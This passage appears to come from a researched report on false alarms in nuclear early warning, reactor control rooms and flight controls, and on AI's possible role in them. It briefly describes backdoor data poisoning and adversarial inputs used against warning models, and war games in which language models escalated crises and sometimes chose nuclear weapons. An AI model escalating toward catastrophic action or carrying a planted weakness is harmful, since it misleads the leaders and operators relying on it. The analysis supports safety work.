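| Evidence | Attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | about 100,000 | about 1% |
| Two independent sensors that agree | 980 | 10 | about 99% |
| Two sensors that agree, where the second repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms | 980 | about 10,000 | about 9% |

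If the second sensor repeats just 1% of the first one's false alarms, an alarm from both has only about a 50% chance of being real. For that chance to reach 90%, the second sensor must repeat no more than about one in 1,000 false alarms. If the second sensor stays silent, the probability of an attack falls from 1% to about 0.01%. In June 1980, the silent sensors therefore deserved far more weight than the numbers on the screen.

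Requiring two sensors to agree has a price. The system in the example misses 2% of attacks instead of 1%.

The result also depends heavily on p, which nobody can measure. If leaders in a crisis believe the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, the same single alarm seems 91% likely to be real. The political scientist Scott Sagan has warned that officials might have reacted more dangerously to the American false alarms at a time of serious tension with Moscow. One reason is that a higher p would have made the false alarms from the same faulty chip much more convincing.

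Engineers can test the false-alarm rate of one sensor. About 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 hours. If two sensors with that rate err independently, they should falsely agree only about once in 100 million hours, but testing this the same way would take about 34,000 years. Engineers therefore have to argue for independence from the way the sensors work.

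### Why the rules ask for two kinds of sensor

The physical argument is strongest when the sensors detect different things, and for this reason American warning rules call for confirmation by two kinds of sensor, normally infrared satellites and radar. The military term is "dual phenomenology". In 1960, an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. The moon does not look like rocket exhaust to an infrared satellite. Sunlight on clouds, the probable cause in 1983, does not produce a radar echo. (Reactor protection systems use a related idea when they compare several channels before shutting a reactor down.)

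A second satellite of the same type and at the same angle could have detected the same reflections as the first. The Soviets made the two satellites more independent by using a different angle for the second, but an error in their shared software could still have affected both.

Requiring confirmation from two kinds of sensor would not have prevented the American false alarms, because the simulated attack and the faulty messages came from computers that handled data from every sensor. The duty officers could discover the error only by bypassing those computers, either by phoning NORAD or by looking at data directly from the sensors. A warning rule should therefore also require the confirmation to arrive by a separate route.

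Confirming a warning also takes time. If a satellite detects a launch 30 minutes before impact and radar can see the missile only 15 minutes before impact, a leader who waits for radar gives up half the available time. If a submarine launches the missile from close to the coast, there may be no time to wait.

The two superpowers dealt with the risk of false warnings differently. In the late 1970s, American planners included an option to launch missiles while under attack, before Soviet warheads could destroy them on the ground. Odom objected in 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" for this and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos (National Security Archive, 2019). The Soviet Union planned to absorb the first explosions and retaliate with whatever survived. That made a false alarm much less dangerous, but Soviet leaders had to accept in advance that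 they might lose most of their missiles. Russia's published doctrine is now closer to the American option. Since 2020 it has allowed nuclear use after "reliable data" on a missile launch, though Podvig suspects that this is partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain.

### What is publicly known about AI in nuclear command

Experts disagree about whether AI is already part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network that carries warnings to leaders and orders to the forces. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* states that simpler forms of AI are already in use in areas that include early-warning sensors, but it doesn't name the sensors or give other details. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants in a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists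 also assumed that parts of the network contain AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a former head of the military AI project Project Maven, writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into nuclear command and control systems. He does expect AI to enter these systems over the next decade. Disagreement about AI's role in them may partly be about definitions, because some people would count statistical software that filters sensor noise as AI and others would not.

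General Anthony Cotton, the commander of STRATCOM, said in 2024 that the command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, was exploring "all possible technologies" to modernize the network. In March 2025, he told senators that STRATCOM would use AI to speed up decisions but that it would remain subordinate to human authority.

Shanahan worries more about AI influencing nuclear decisions indirectly. A vision model in Maven or a language model that an analyst uses for a routine assessment could affect what a president hears in a nuclear crisis, and the president might not know that AI was involved. The false report about the Chinese ship spread in a similar way, and nuclear planners also read intelligence reports.

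### Training a detector for an attack that has never happened

Developers of a learned missile detector would have plenty of real launches to train it on. American sensors in 1979 and 1980 picked up enough missile launches and other physical signals to justify more than 3,000 conference calls, and countries have tested missiles and launched satellites ever since. But nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to simulate one, including hundreds of simultaneous launches, decoys, jamming and explosions that disturb the sensors.

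A model trained on simulations may learn patterns specific to the simulator. For example, if the simulated missiles all launch at regular intervals, the model may treat regular intervals as a sign of an attack and underrate a real attack with less regular launches. Tests on more attacks from the same simulator would not reveal the problem. A contractor could therefore report 99% detection of simulated attacks without showing how well the model would detect a real one.

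The 1979 false alarm would be particularly hard for a machine learning system to handle. The false data simulated an attack, so a detector trained on simulated attacks might have identified them as an attack with high confidence. Software that checks for out-of-distribution inputs, which engineers are also developing for neural networks in aircraft, would probably have found nothing unusual.

The sunlight in 1983 poses the opposite problem. It was a real signal, but it appeared only when the sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up, so training data collected in other months might contain no examples. With the right data, a learned detector could handle this case better than fixed rules. According to Forden and colleagues, Russia had more than 15 years of records of such natural effects by 2000.

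An adversary may also deceive the system. The Federation of American Scientists memo mentions false training data that plants a hidden weakness in a model, and inputs designed to make a working model misread them. Such attacks could create a false alarm or hide a real launch. The arithmetic above does not cover them because it assumes that false alarms are accidental, whereas someone who understands both sensors can try to fool them at the same moment. Hart and Goldwater already worried in 1980 that an enemy might feed stray data into the warning system to confuse its operators.

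Sensor fusion can remove the independence that the two-sensor rule depends on. Suppose the satellite reports a launch and the software points the radar at that part of the sky. To avoid missing a faint missile, the software also lowers the radar's alarm threshold there, so the radar now mistakes noise for a missile one time in ten. It will therefore confirm about 10% of the satellite's false alarms. This is the 9% case in the table, although the sensors are of different kinds and neither has broken down.

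A leader who sees only a combined figure, such as "attack, 97% confidence", can't tell whether the two sensors' results are independent. A safer design would assess each sensor's data separately before sharing results between them, and would show both assessments on the screen. The designers would also have to list everything the two sensors have in common, including networks, clocks and training data.

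### More time or more confidence

The case for AI in early warning is that it could sort large amounts of satellite and radar data faster than people can, giving leaders more time to think. It could also reduce false alarms. A classifier that recognized sunlight on clouds might have prevented the one Petrov faced.

Reducing false alarms would help, but operators would still need more than one sensor. If AI cut the false-alarm rate in the example by a factor of ten, a single alarm would still be correct only about 9% of the time. An operator who had not seen a false alarm in years might think the next alarm was much more likely than that to be correct.

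Shanahan expects AI to create false confidence in the information that leaders receive. He also worries about automation bias, which he thinks would be worse under the time pressure and stress of a nuclear crisis. The specialists who met in February 2026 raised another objection. Delay can be useful because it gives officials time to phone the other side, and faster systems may take that time away.

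The 1980 alarm supports the second objection more than the case for speed. NORAD gave the all-clear three minutes after the first false number, but the alarm continued for another half hour, so faster detection would have saved very little of that time. The duty officers were following procedures for responding to a threat, and according to Podvig their checklists had no option for a display that nobody trusted. SAC's second alert, on 6 June, lasted until 17 minutes after the first false number, long after NORAD had ruled out an attack.

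A satellite's error started the 1983 alarm, so better detection would have helped. AI therefore seems most promising for recognizing natural effects that look like launches, as long as people can still see the original signal and confirmation from a different kind of sensor is required. Leaders will gain any time it saves only if procedures reserve that time for checking instead of moving the decision earlier.

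In war games run by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, language models sometimes escalated a crisis and in rare cases chose nuclear weapons. Such games are evidence about the advice these models give, not about how well they read sensors.

### Human control and what the human is told

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, contains a similar statement of policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

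Both commitments address the danger of a machine that launches weapons by itself. But suppose a president receives a warning of an attack with 97% confidence, based on the fused radar and satellite data described above. She consults her advisers, orders retaliation and confirms her identity, and officers carry out the order. People have made every decision, which appears to satisfy the wording of both commitments, but the attack was only 9% likely. People were also in control throughout the night of 3 June 1980, when bomber crews started their engines because a faulty chip had caused a false warning.

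In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had already gone further, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" would cover early warning, although the text doesn't mention AI. Human involvement also doesn't guarantee that the information is right. Shanahan notes that the draft of a later US declaration on military AI contained similar wording, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

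Proposals that deal with information mostly concern testing and disclosure. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. That would not show which sentence was false, just as a label on the ship report would not, and a president with a few minutes to decide could do little with a general warning about AI.

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that several defense and nuclear agencies write a common method for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear systems. Testers would measure how often a model invents information when given data like the data it would process in service. They would also observe how operators use the model when tired, distracted or under pressure, and would attack it as an enemy might. The memo also suggests giving two Pentagon bodies with AI expertise a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which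 oversees the arsenal.

The Federation's 2026 report adds tests for false alarms and for the performance of people and AI together. It also recommends barriers to stop a tool approved for a task such as maintenance from gradually being used in decision-making. These are options for discussion, and the participants did not formally endorse them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, funded the work.

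Testing with tired operators seems especially valuable, because the 1980 records show people reacting to numbers that their own sensors contradicted. However, no test can directly establish that two sensors will almost never be wrong together. A rule about information would therefore also have to require that the president receive the result from each kind of sensor separately, along with the route it took and which models, if any, processed it. Neither the Biden-Xi statement nor the quoted part of section 1638 requires this.

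## Reactor control rooms: from Three Mile Island to language-model assistants

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a minor fault at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania set off the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped from one of the plant's two reactors for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators cut it back because they believed the reactor had too much water. The fuel overheated, and later examination showed that about half of it had melted. In *The Need for Change* (1979), the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the radioactivity released would have a negligible effect on people's physical health.

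The Three Mile Island accident involved no AI. The important readings were true, but people drew the wrong conclusions from them. In the false missile warning of June 1980, by contrast, a failed chip put false numbers on the screens.

### How true readings gave a false picture

The reactor heats water under enough pressure to keep it liquid. A tank called the pressurizer maintains this pressure. It holds water with steam above it, normally the only steam in the reactor's cooling circuit, and the relief valve is on top.

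The accident began when the pumps that supply water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators could no longer carry away enough heat, so the reactor water expanded and its pressure rose. The relief valve opened, as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive material in the fuel continued to produce about 6% as much heat as before, so the core still needed cooling.

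The valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open. A control-room light indicated that the electric power that had opened the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They needed the valve's measured state, its actual position as detected by a sensor, but the light showed its commanded state, the position it had been signaled to take. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* lists the lack of a valve-position indicator among the root causes and says a "command to close" signal is not an adequate substitute.

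The plant had installed the light as an improvement after the relief valve stuck open a year earlier, according to the President's Commission.

Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators had been trained never to let this tank fill up, because the pressure would then be hard to control. After about two and a half minutes, an operator stopped one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

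The water level in the pressurizer really was high, but it no longer showed how much water was in the reactor. Water boils at about 650°F at the plant's normal pressure of 2,155 pounds per square inch, but at about 555°F at half that pressure. Water at 580°F, which is liquid at normal pressure, would therefore boil if the pressure fell by half. As the pressure fell, steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there stayed high while the reactor was losing water. The control room displayed temperature and pressure, but no instrument combined them to show that the water was boiling.

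| Reading | What was happening | What the operators concluded |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve light | The valve had lost power but was stuck open | The valve was closed |
| A high water level in the pressurizer | Steam in the reactor was pushing water into the tank | The whole system was nearly full |
| A drain pipe at up to 285°F | Steam was still escaping through the valve | The pipe was cooling slowly after the valve had closed |
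| Severe vibration in the main coolant pumps | The pumps were moving steam as well as water | The pumps might break and should be off |

The temperature of the drain pipe was the operators' best chance to discover the mistake. One emergency procedure stated that 200°F meant an open relief valve, and another told operators to close a backup block valve at 130°F. But the pipe was usually hot because a valve had been leaking slightly. The plant's logs contained readings of about 198°F, and the shift supervisor remembered some just over 200°F from before the accident. The crew had become used to temperatures at which its own procedures required closing the block valve.

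Around 6 a.m., a representative of the reactor's manufacturer asked over the phone whether anyone had shut the block valve. The operators shut it at 6:22, though the commission could not establish whether his question was the reason. An operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift in one account, and in another said the crew could think of nothing else to try. If either newcomer prompted the decision, the crew benefited from someone who had not spent two hours believing that the relief valve was closed. Nearly another hour passed before the operators turned the emergency pumps back up.

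### Changes after the accident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room, as described in its *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. The signal could come from a position sensor on the valve or a flow detector in the pipe behind it. A flow detector has the advantage of responding to the leak itself. Plants also installed meters that compare temperature with pressure to show how close the water is to boiling.

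The old emergency procedures assumed that operators knew which accident they were dealing with. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, pointed out that they gave no step-by-step way to find out. The newer procedures start from symptoms. An operator checks whether the core has enough water, whether heat is leaving it and how close the water is to boiling, and acts on the answers before anyone has found the cause. These procedures require operators to keep the emergency pumps running if the water is too close to boiling, even when the pressurizer level is high. At Three Mile Island, that would have prevented the damage even if nobody had noticed the stuck valve.

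Procedures can also be wrong. The NRC's *Task I.C Operating Procedures* describes computer analyses that the agency used to check the methods behind the new emergency procedures.

Alarms were another problem. More than 100 went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind and at one point jammed. Some relevant indicators were on the back of the control panel. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," one operator told the commission. The company that designed the control room had recognized the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it.

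NRC's *Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737* covers reviews of control room design and a display that brings the most important safety readings together. NRC's *Task I.D* describes a proposed study of displays that show when safety equipment is bypassed or out of service. At Three Mile Island, two valves in the backup water supply to the steam generators were wrongly shut for the first eight minutes, and a maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed it. (The commission found that this did not significantly affect the outcome, though it added to the confusion.)

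Software that hides minor alarms may also hide an important one. A safer design ranks the alarms and lets operators open the full list. A language model that summarizes an alarm log may also leave out an important alarm, and its selection is harder to check before an accident than a ranking rule, which engineers can read and test.

### Why automatic protection is separate from advice

An NRC guide on accident instruments explains that operators may not know at first which accident is happening. For this reason, designers made the reactor shutdown and some other safety actions automatic. The protection system compares measurements such as pressure with fixed limits and shuts down, or "trips", the reactor when a measurement crosses its limit, whatever the cause. Engineers can test each part by feeding in a value above the limit and checking that it responds.

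US rules also require designers to separate protection systems from control systems, so that protection still works if a control system fails. Separating protection systems from software that advises operators makes sense for a similar reason. If the two shared a computer, one fault could mislead the operators and disable the protection at the same time.

Many reactors measure each important quantity through four channels and trip when at least two of them call for it. Suppose that each channel has a 1% chance of calling for a trip when nothing is wrong, and a 1% chance of failing to call for one when it should. If the channels fail independently, the chance of a spurious trip is

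1 − 0.99⁴ − 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06%

The reactor fails to trip only if at least three channels fail, which has a chance of

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004, or 0.0004%

| Rule | Spurious trip | Failure to trip |
|---|---|---|
| Any one channel can trip the reactor | 3.9% | 0.000001% |
| Two of four must agree | 0.06% | 0.0004% |
| All four must agree | 0.000001% | 3.9% |

Requiring two votes makes spurious trips about 66 times rarer than if one channel were enough, while a failure to trip remains very unlikely. Technicians can also take one channel out for testing and leave a two-out-of-three vote in place. (Airliners compare several sensors too, under different selection rules.)

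These figures no longer hold when channels fail from a shared cause. A technician may calibrate all four channels against the same faulty gauge, or all four may run the same faulty software. If just 5% of each channel's errors come from a cause that affects all four at once, the chance of a failure to trip rises more than 100-fold, from 0.0004% to about 0.05%. The chance of a spurious trip rises only from 0.06% to about 0.10%. Adding a fifth identical channel would barely help, because the shared cause would affect it as well.

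Designers can reduce this problem by measuring several different conditions. In 1975, the NRC adopted criteria for sealing a reactor's containment building when any two of three conditions occurred: high pressure, high radiation or the start of emergency cooling. The reactor at Three Mile Island was exempt because it already had its construction permit. Its containment building sealed on high pressure alone, nearly four hours into the accident, although the commission thought the delay made little difference.

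Voting also doesn't help when people misunderstand a correct measurement. Any number of level sensors on the pressurizer would have correctly shown a high level.

Above all, the accident showed that separating automatic protection from advice does not stop people from overriding the protection. The reactor shut down automatically in 8 seconds and the emergency pumps started automatically within about two minutes, but the operators then turned the pumps down. Operators need some power to override because an automatic system can start unnecessarily and cause damage. An operator's false belief about the plant can therefore affect a safety system even when the source of that belief has no direct connection to it.

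### Document search at Diablo Canyon and across the US fleet

In November 2024, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) and the startup Atomic Canyon announced the first on-site use of generative AI at an American nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon in California. The tool, Neutron Enterprise, searches the plant's records. PG&E's Maureen Zawalick called it a "copilot", not a "decision-maker", according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used at a nuclear power plant* (2025). She estimated that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching those records.

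Zawalick told Business Insider (2026) that staff would normally take about 180 days to collect the documentation required before a valve repair, and that a team of the same size could do it in 40 with the tool. This is a customer's estimate for one kind of job, and it does not include an error rate.

In August 2026, Atomic Canyon and three industry organizations launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for US nuclear plants. One part answers questions from regulations, standards and technical reports, and another finds records of earlier events at other plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. A six-month pilot had included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. AI tools have been offered to nearly all of the 94 US reactors this year and accepted at most of them, according to an IEEE Spectrum article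 quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

Like other retrieval systems, these tools can cite a real document that does not support the answer. In *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, a presentation to the NRC's AI symposium, Austin (2026) warned on the first slide that all the screenshots showed "unverified output". That label is sensible for a demonstration, but an engineer using the tool every day would soon stop noticing it.

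Developers are also extending the tools toward decision support. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes NIVA as a way to help plant operators with "more informed decision-making and problem-solving". A third NIVA assistant, for troubleshooting, is in development. Austin describes its output as plans for dealing with degraded components or system conditions. In 2024, executives at Diablo Canyon and Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that Neutron could eventually play a more direct role in plant construction and operations.

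A wrong answer about a past maintenance job will probably cost time. A wrong troubleshooting plan could lead someone to close the wrong valve.

### Language models that read plant data

Researchers have begun giving language models sensor readings and asking them what is wrong. Most of this work uses simulators or non-nuclear industrial plants, so it shows what kinds of error to expect but not how often they would occur in a reactor.

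*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) gives the clearest figures on false alarms. It used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, to compare language models working alone, a specialist diagnostic program, and the same models with access to the program's result. In 25 runs, nothing was wrong with the simulated plant.

| Source of the diagnosis | False faults reported | Rate |
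|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 8 of 175 | 4.6% |
| Specialist program | 14 of 25 | 56% |
| Language models with the program's result | 17 of 175 | 9.7% |

In 94 cases, a language model working alone correctly found no fault but the program reported one. After seeing the program's result, the model kept the right answer in 80 cases and adopted the false fault in 14. The false fault was always number 15 in the simulation, a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling water.

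The models therefore didn't follow most of the bad advice. The difference between 4.6% and 9.7% could be chance, so it doesn't show that the program made them worse. The analysis was done after the main experiment and covers only normal runs, so it doesn't show how many real faults each source missed. According to the paper, these rates also shouldn't be treated as how often alarms would sound in a working plant. Still, an operator who saw the program and a language model both report a sticking valve might count this as two opinions, even if the model had copied the program.

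*Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2025) tested how best to present sensor data to a model. The models did better with summary statistics than with raw readings. Several models with specialized instructions were more sensitive in classifying faults than a single model. All struggled to adjust their predictions when faults came and went repeatedly. The researchers, who work at Hitachi, see promise in the method partly because a model can explain its diagnosis in words, though a readable explanation is not evidence that the diagnosis is right.

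*Narrow and Deep* (2026) tests a different danger, using nine tasks based on records from a real industrial plant. The model could read the data but not change it. Each task includes traps, where the data could lead to a plausible mistake. For example, the label on one humidity sensor suggests the wrong location. Four tasks come from real incidents, including a chain of shutdowns at low airflow. The researchers registered the design before running it, which makes it harder to pick favorable results afterwards. A nuclear version could include a light labeled "relief valve closed" that shows only that the valve was commanded to close.

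An assistant on a reactor test rig shows how an assumed value can look like a measurement. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a language model that receives live data from an electrically heated rig and takes questions such as whether it is safe to increase reactor power. Ordinary software first calculates several quantities and adds them to the model's input, which is sensible because language models can make arithmetic errors. But the software calculates "electricity power" by multiplying the total power by 0.45, a fixed efficiency. If the real efficiency fell to 0.30, the calculated figure would not change, and the model could report that output was normal. This does no harm on a test rig, but in a control room each number would need a label showing whether it came from a sensor, a calculation or a command.

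*PS-HalluBench* (2026), a related benchmark for electric grids, put 200 questions to ten language models and graded all 2,000 answers. It tests for errors that include assumed connections between parts of a network, wrong calculations, recommendations that break operating limits and confident answers when essential information is missing. The researchers report that giving the models a power-flow calculator and a verified map of the network made their conclusions about numbers and connections more reliable. A reactor assistant could use a plant simulator in the same way, though an error in the simulator would then affect every answer.

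*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) also tests models on reactor operator licensing questions. A high score would show that a model knows how a plant works, but every operator on duty at Three Mile Island held an NRC license. The President's Commission criticized the plant's owner for treating a pass in the NRC's exam as proof of satisfactory training. Treating a model's exam score as proof that it can diagnose a fault would be a similar mistake.

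*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) presents a small language model trained to control a reactor rather than only give advice. The model was validated only in a simulator.

### Where an assistant could help, and where it could mislead

Three Mile Island is a good argument for better search. In September 1977, the relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly cut back emergency cooling. The reactor was at only 9% power and someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at the company that had supplied both plants urged it in writing to send operators clear instructions, but it did not.

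A tool that found the Davis-Besse incident when an operator typed "level rising, pressure falling" might have ended the Three Mile Island accident early. The crew had more than an hour before the worst damage, enough time for a search. But the tool would have needed access to the engineer's memo, which was internal to the manufacturer. The 2019 remark about the Minab school was inaccessible for a similar reason. Better search software alone would not have been enough in either case.

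The other main benefit is earlier fault detection. Conventional alarms sound when a reading crosses a fixed limit, but a learned model can detect an unusual pattern before then, as *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) explains. Suppose a pump bearing that normally runs at 60°C begins to warm by half a degree a day. An alarm set at 90°C would sound after 60 days. Software that reports a rise of 5°C above normal would do so after 10 days, which leaves time to plan a repair. This kind of detection doesn't require a language model, and the paper doesn't use one.

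A system that learns from a plant's own history may learn to accept the same abnormal readings that its operators do. Given the records from Three Mile Island, it might have treated about 200°F as normal for the drain pipe, as the crew did, but it would probably have flagged 285°F.

Wrong numbers and procedure steps are the main danger from a language model. If an operator had asked one at what pipe temperature to close the block valve, it could have answered 130°F or 200°F and cited a genuine procedure, but only the 130°F figure came with an instruction to close the valve. A model might also leave out the word "not", combine steps from two similar procedures or give the limit for the plant's other reactor, in a sentence that reads as smoothly as a correct one.

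The simplest protection is for the tool to open the approved procedure at the right page so the operator can read the step there. Suppose a search takes 30 minutes by hand, or 2 minutes with an assistant plus 5 minutes to check the original. Applied to all 15,000 hours at Diablo Canyon, that would still save 11,500 hours a year. Checking is harder in an emergency, when an operator may not have 5 minutes. But emergency procedures are short enough to keep within reach, and operators practice them, so a generated answer adds little there.

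### What regulators require

No public evidence shows that any regulator has approved a language model to shut down a reactor, start emergency cooling or change the limits of a protection system. In the United States, any such use would have to meet existing rules on independence, testing and quality, and a developer would probably struggle to show that a model responds correctly to every possible input. A document-search tool with no connection to plant equipment faces far fewer obstacles.

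Rules specific to AI are still mostly at the stage of principles. In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published a joint paper on developing AI systems for nuclear uses, which they say represents neither requirements nor guidance (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, the paper covers human factors, how to fit AI into existing plants, and how to manage a system according to its degree of autonomy and the consequences of its failure. In a briefing on the paper, the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024) puts existing safety and security engineering principles first on its list of considerations.

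The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* in 2025. The IAEA does not license reactors, so any binding rule has to come from national regulators.

The NRC plans to publish a new AI strategy within months. At its AI workshop in September 2026, officials spoke mainly about the agency's own work, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. The NRC's chief AI officer wants inspectors to spend less time on administration and technical reviewers to find information faster. If reviewers use assistants built on the same documents as the plants' assistants, both could retrieve the same outdated page, making the regulator's review a less independent check than it appears.

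Grading AI by the consequences of failure and by autonomy makes sense, but an assistant with little autonomy can still affect safety. Suppose an operator asks when it is safe to stop the emergency pumps, and the assistant gives a rule from a withdrawn procedure that mentions only the pressurizer level. The operator stops the pumps and the core loses cooling, as it did in 1979, even though the assistant controlled no equipment. The joint paper's call for "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI, as quoted by NucNet, addresses this danger only in general terms. A plant could address it more directly by barring operators from using generated answers in any decision to stop or bypass a safety system, and by requiring them to confirm the conditions from the approved procedure and the instruments.

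## False air data in flight controls: Qantas 72, the 737 MAX and the A320

At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back automatic protection that was working correctly. On Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, the automatic protection acted on a false reading and pushed the nose down while the captain pulled back on his controls. False readings also led to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In October 2025, an Airbus A320 pitched down unexpectedly, and Airbus later recalled about 6,000 aircraft because radiation might corrupt their flight-control data.

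None of these cases involved AI. Regulators had certified the software, and on Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX it did what its designers had specified.

### Angle of attack and how computers compare sensors

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift up to a point. Beyond that, the air flowing over the wing becomes turbulent and the lift drops quickly. This is a stall, and pilots recover from it by lowering the nose.

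An Airbus A330 normally cruises at an angle of attack of 2 to 3 degrees and stays between 1 and 10 degrees in flight, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on Qantas 72. Most airliners don't show this angle to the pilots, but the A330's flight computers use it to prevent stalls. If the angle gets too high, the computers lower the nose automatically. A falsely high reading can therefore make them lower the nose of an aircraft that is flying normally, and a falsely low one can make them miss a real stall.

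The A330 measures its angle of attack with three small vanes on the fuselage that turn with the airflow. Each vane sends its reading to a separate air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), which also calculates speed, altitude and position. All three units report to the flight computers.

Suppose the three angles are 2.0, 2.1 and 50.6 degrees. Their mean is 18.2 degrees, far above any angle the aircraft should reach. Their median, the middle value, is 2.1 degrees, and it would still be 2.1 if the false reading were 90. Like two-out-of-four voting in reactors, the median tolerates one bad sensor but fails if several go wrong in the same way. With readings of 2.0, 50.5 and 50.6, for example, the median would be 50.5.

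The A330's computers used the median for most air data but not for the angle of attack. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors could be wrong by a similar amount, and the median would then be wrong even if the left sensor was correct. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and added a filter to remove false values.

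### The filter and the two spikes

In simplified form, the filter worked as follows:

1. Every 40 milliseconds, the computer compared all three angles. If one differed from the median by more than a set amount for over a second, the computer rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. In normal operation, it averaged sensors 1 and 2 and limited how fast the result could change.
3. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computer held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and did not use the current readings.
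4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, it took the current average of sensors 1 and 2 once, without limiting the change or comparing the readings with the median.
5. It then went back to step 2.

Airbus included step 4 because it considered 1.2 seconds the longest time the aircraft could rely on an old value while maneuvering. The filter could handle a single spike, a reading that jumped and stayed wrong, or one that drifted steadily away, but not two short spikes if the second was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began.

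Airbus reconstructed the first pitch-down of Qantas 72 by simulation. The normal readings in this table are approximate.

| Time | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computer used | What the filter did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Averaged the two sensors |
| 0 seconds | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | Began to hold the last good value |
| Before 1 second | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Kept the unit in use, because the spike had ended in time |
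| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° | Took the new average without checking it |
| Until about 1.6 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° | Went back to normal averaging |
| After about 1.6 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually | Limited how fast the angle could change |

The limit in step 2 normally protects the aircraft from sudden false values, but here it kept the angle too high after the spike had ended. A median would have stayed close to 2.3 degrees throughout, because sensors 2 and 3 were working.

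### What happened on board

Qantas 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 with 315 people on board. It was at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean when one of its three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) began to send false data. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received warnings that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast.

The speed and altitude on the captain's display were fluctuating, so he flew by the first officer's display and the standby instruments, which were steady. The standby instruments had their own air-pressure sensors, which made them an independent check. However, the flight computers were still receiving angle-of-attack data from the faulty unit.

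Two minutes after the first false data, the computers moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, 10 degrees nose-down. Stall protection contributed 4 degrees, and a function that counters the nose's tendency to rise at high speed contributed the other 6. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 feet before the captain returned it to its cruising altitude.

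The pitch-down threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers had been seated with their belts unfastened. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

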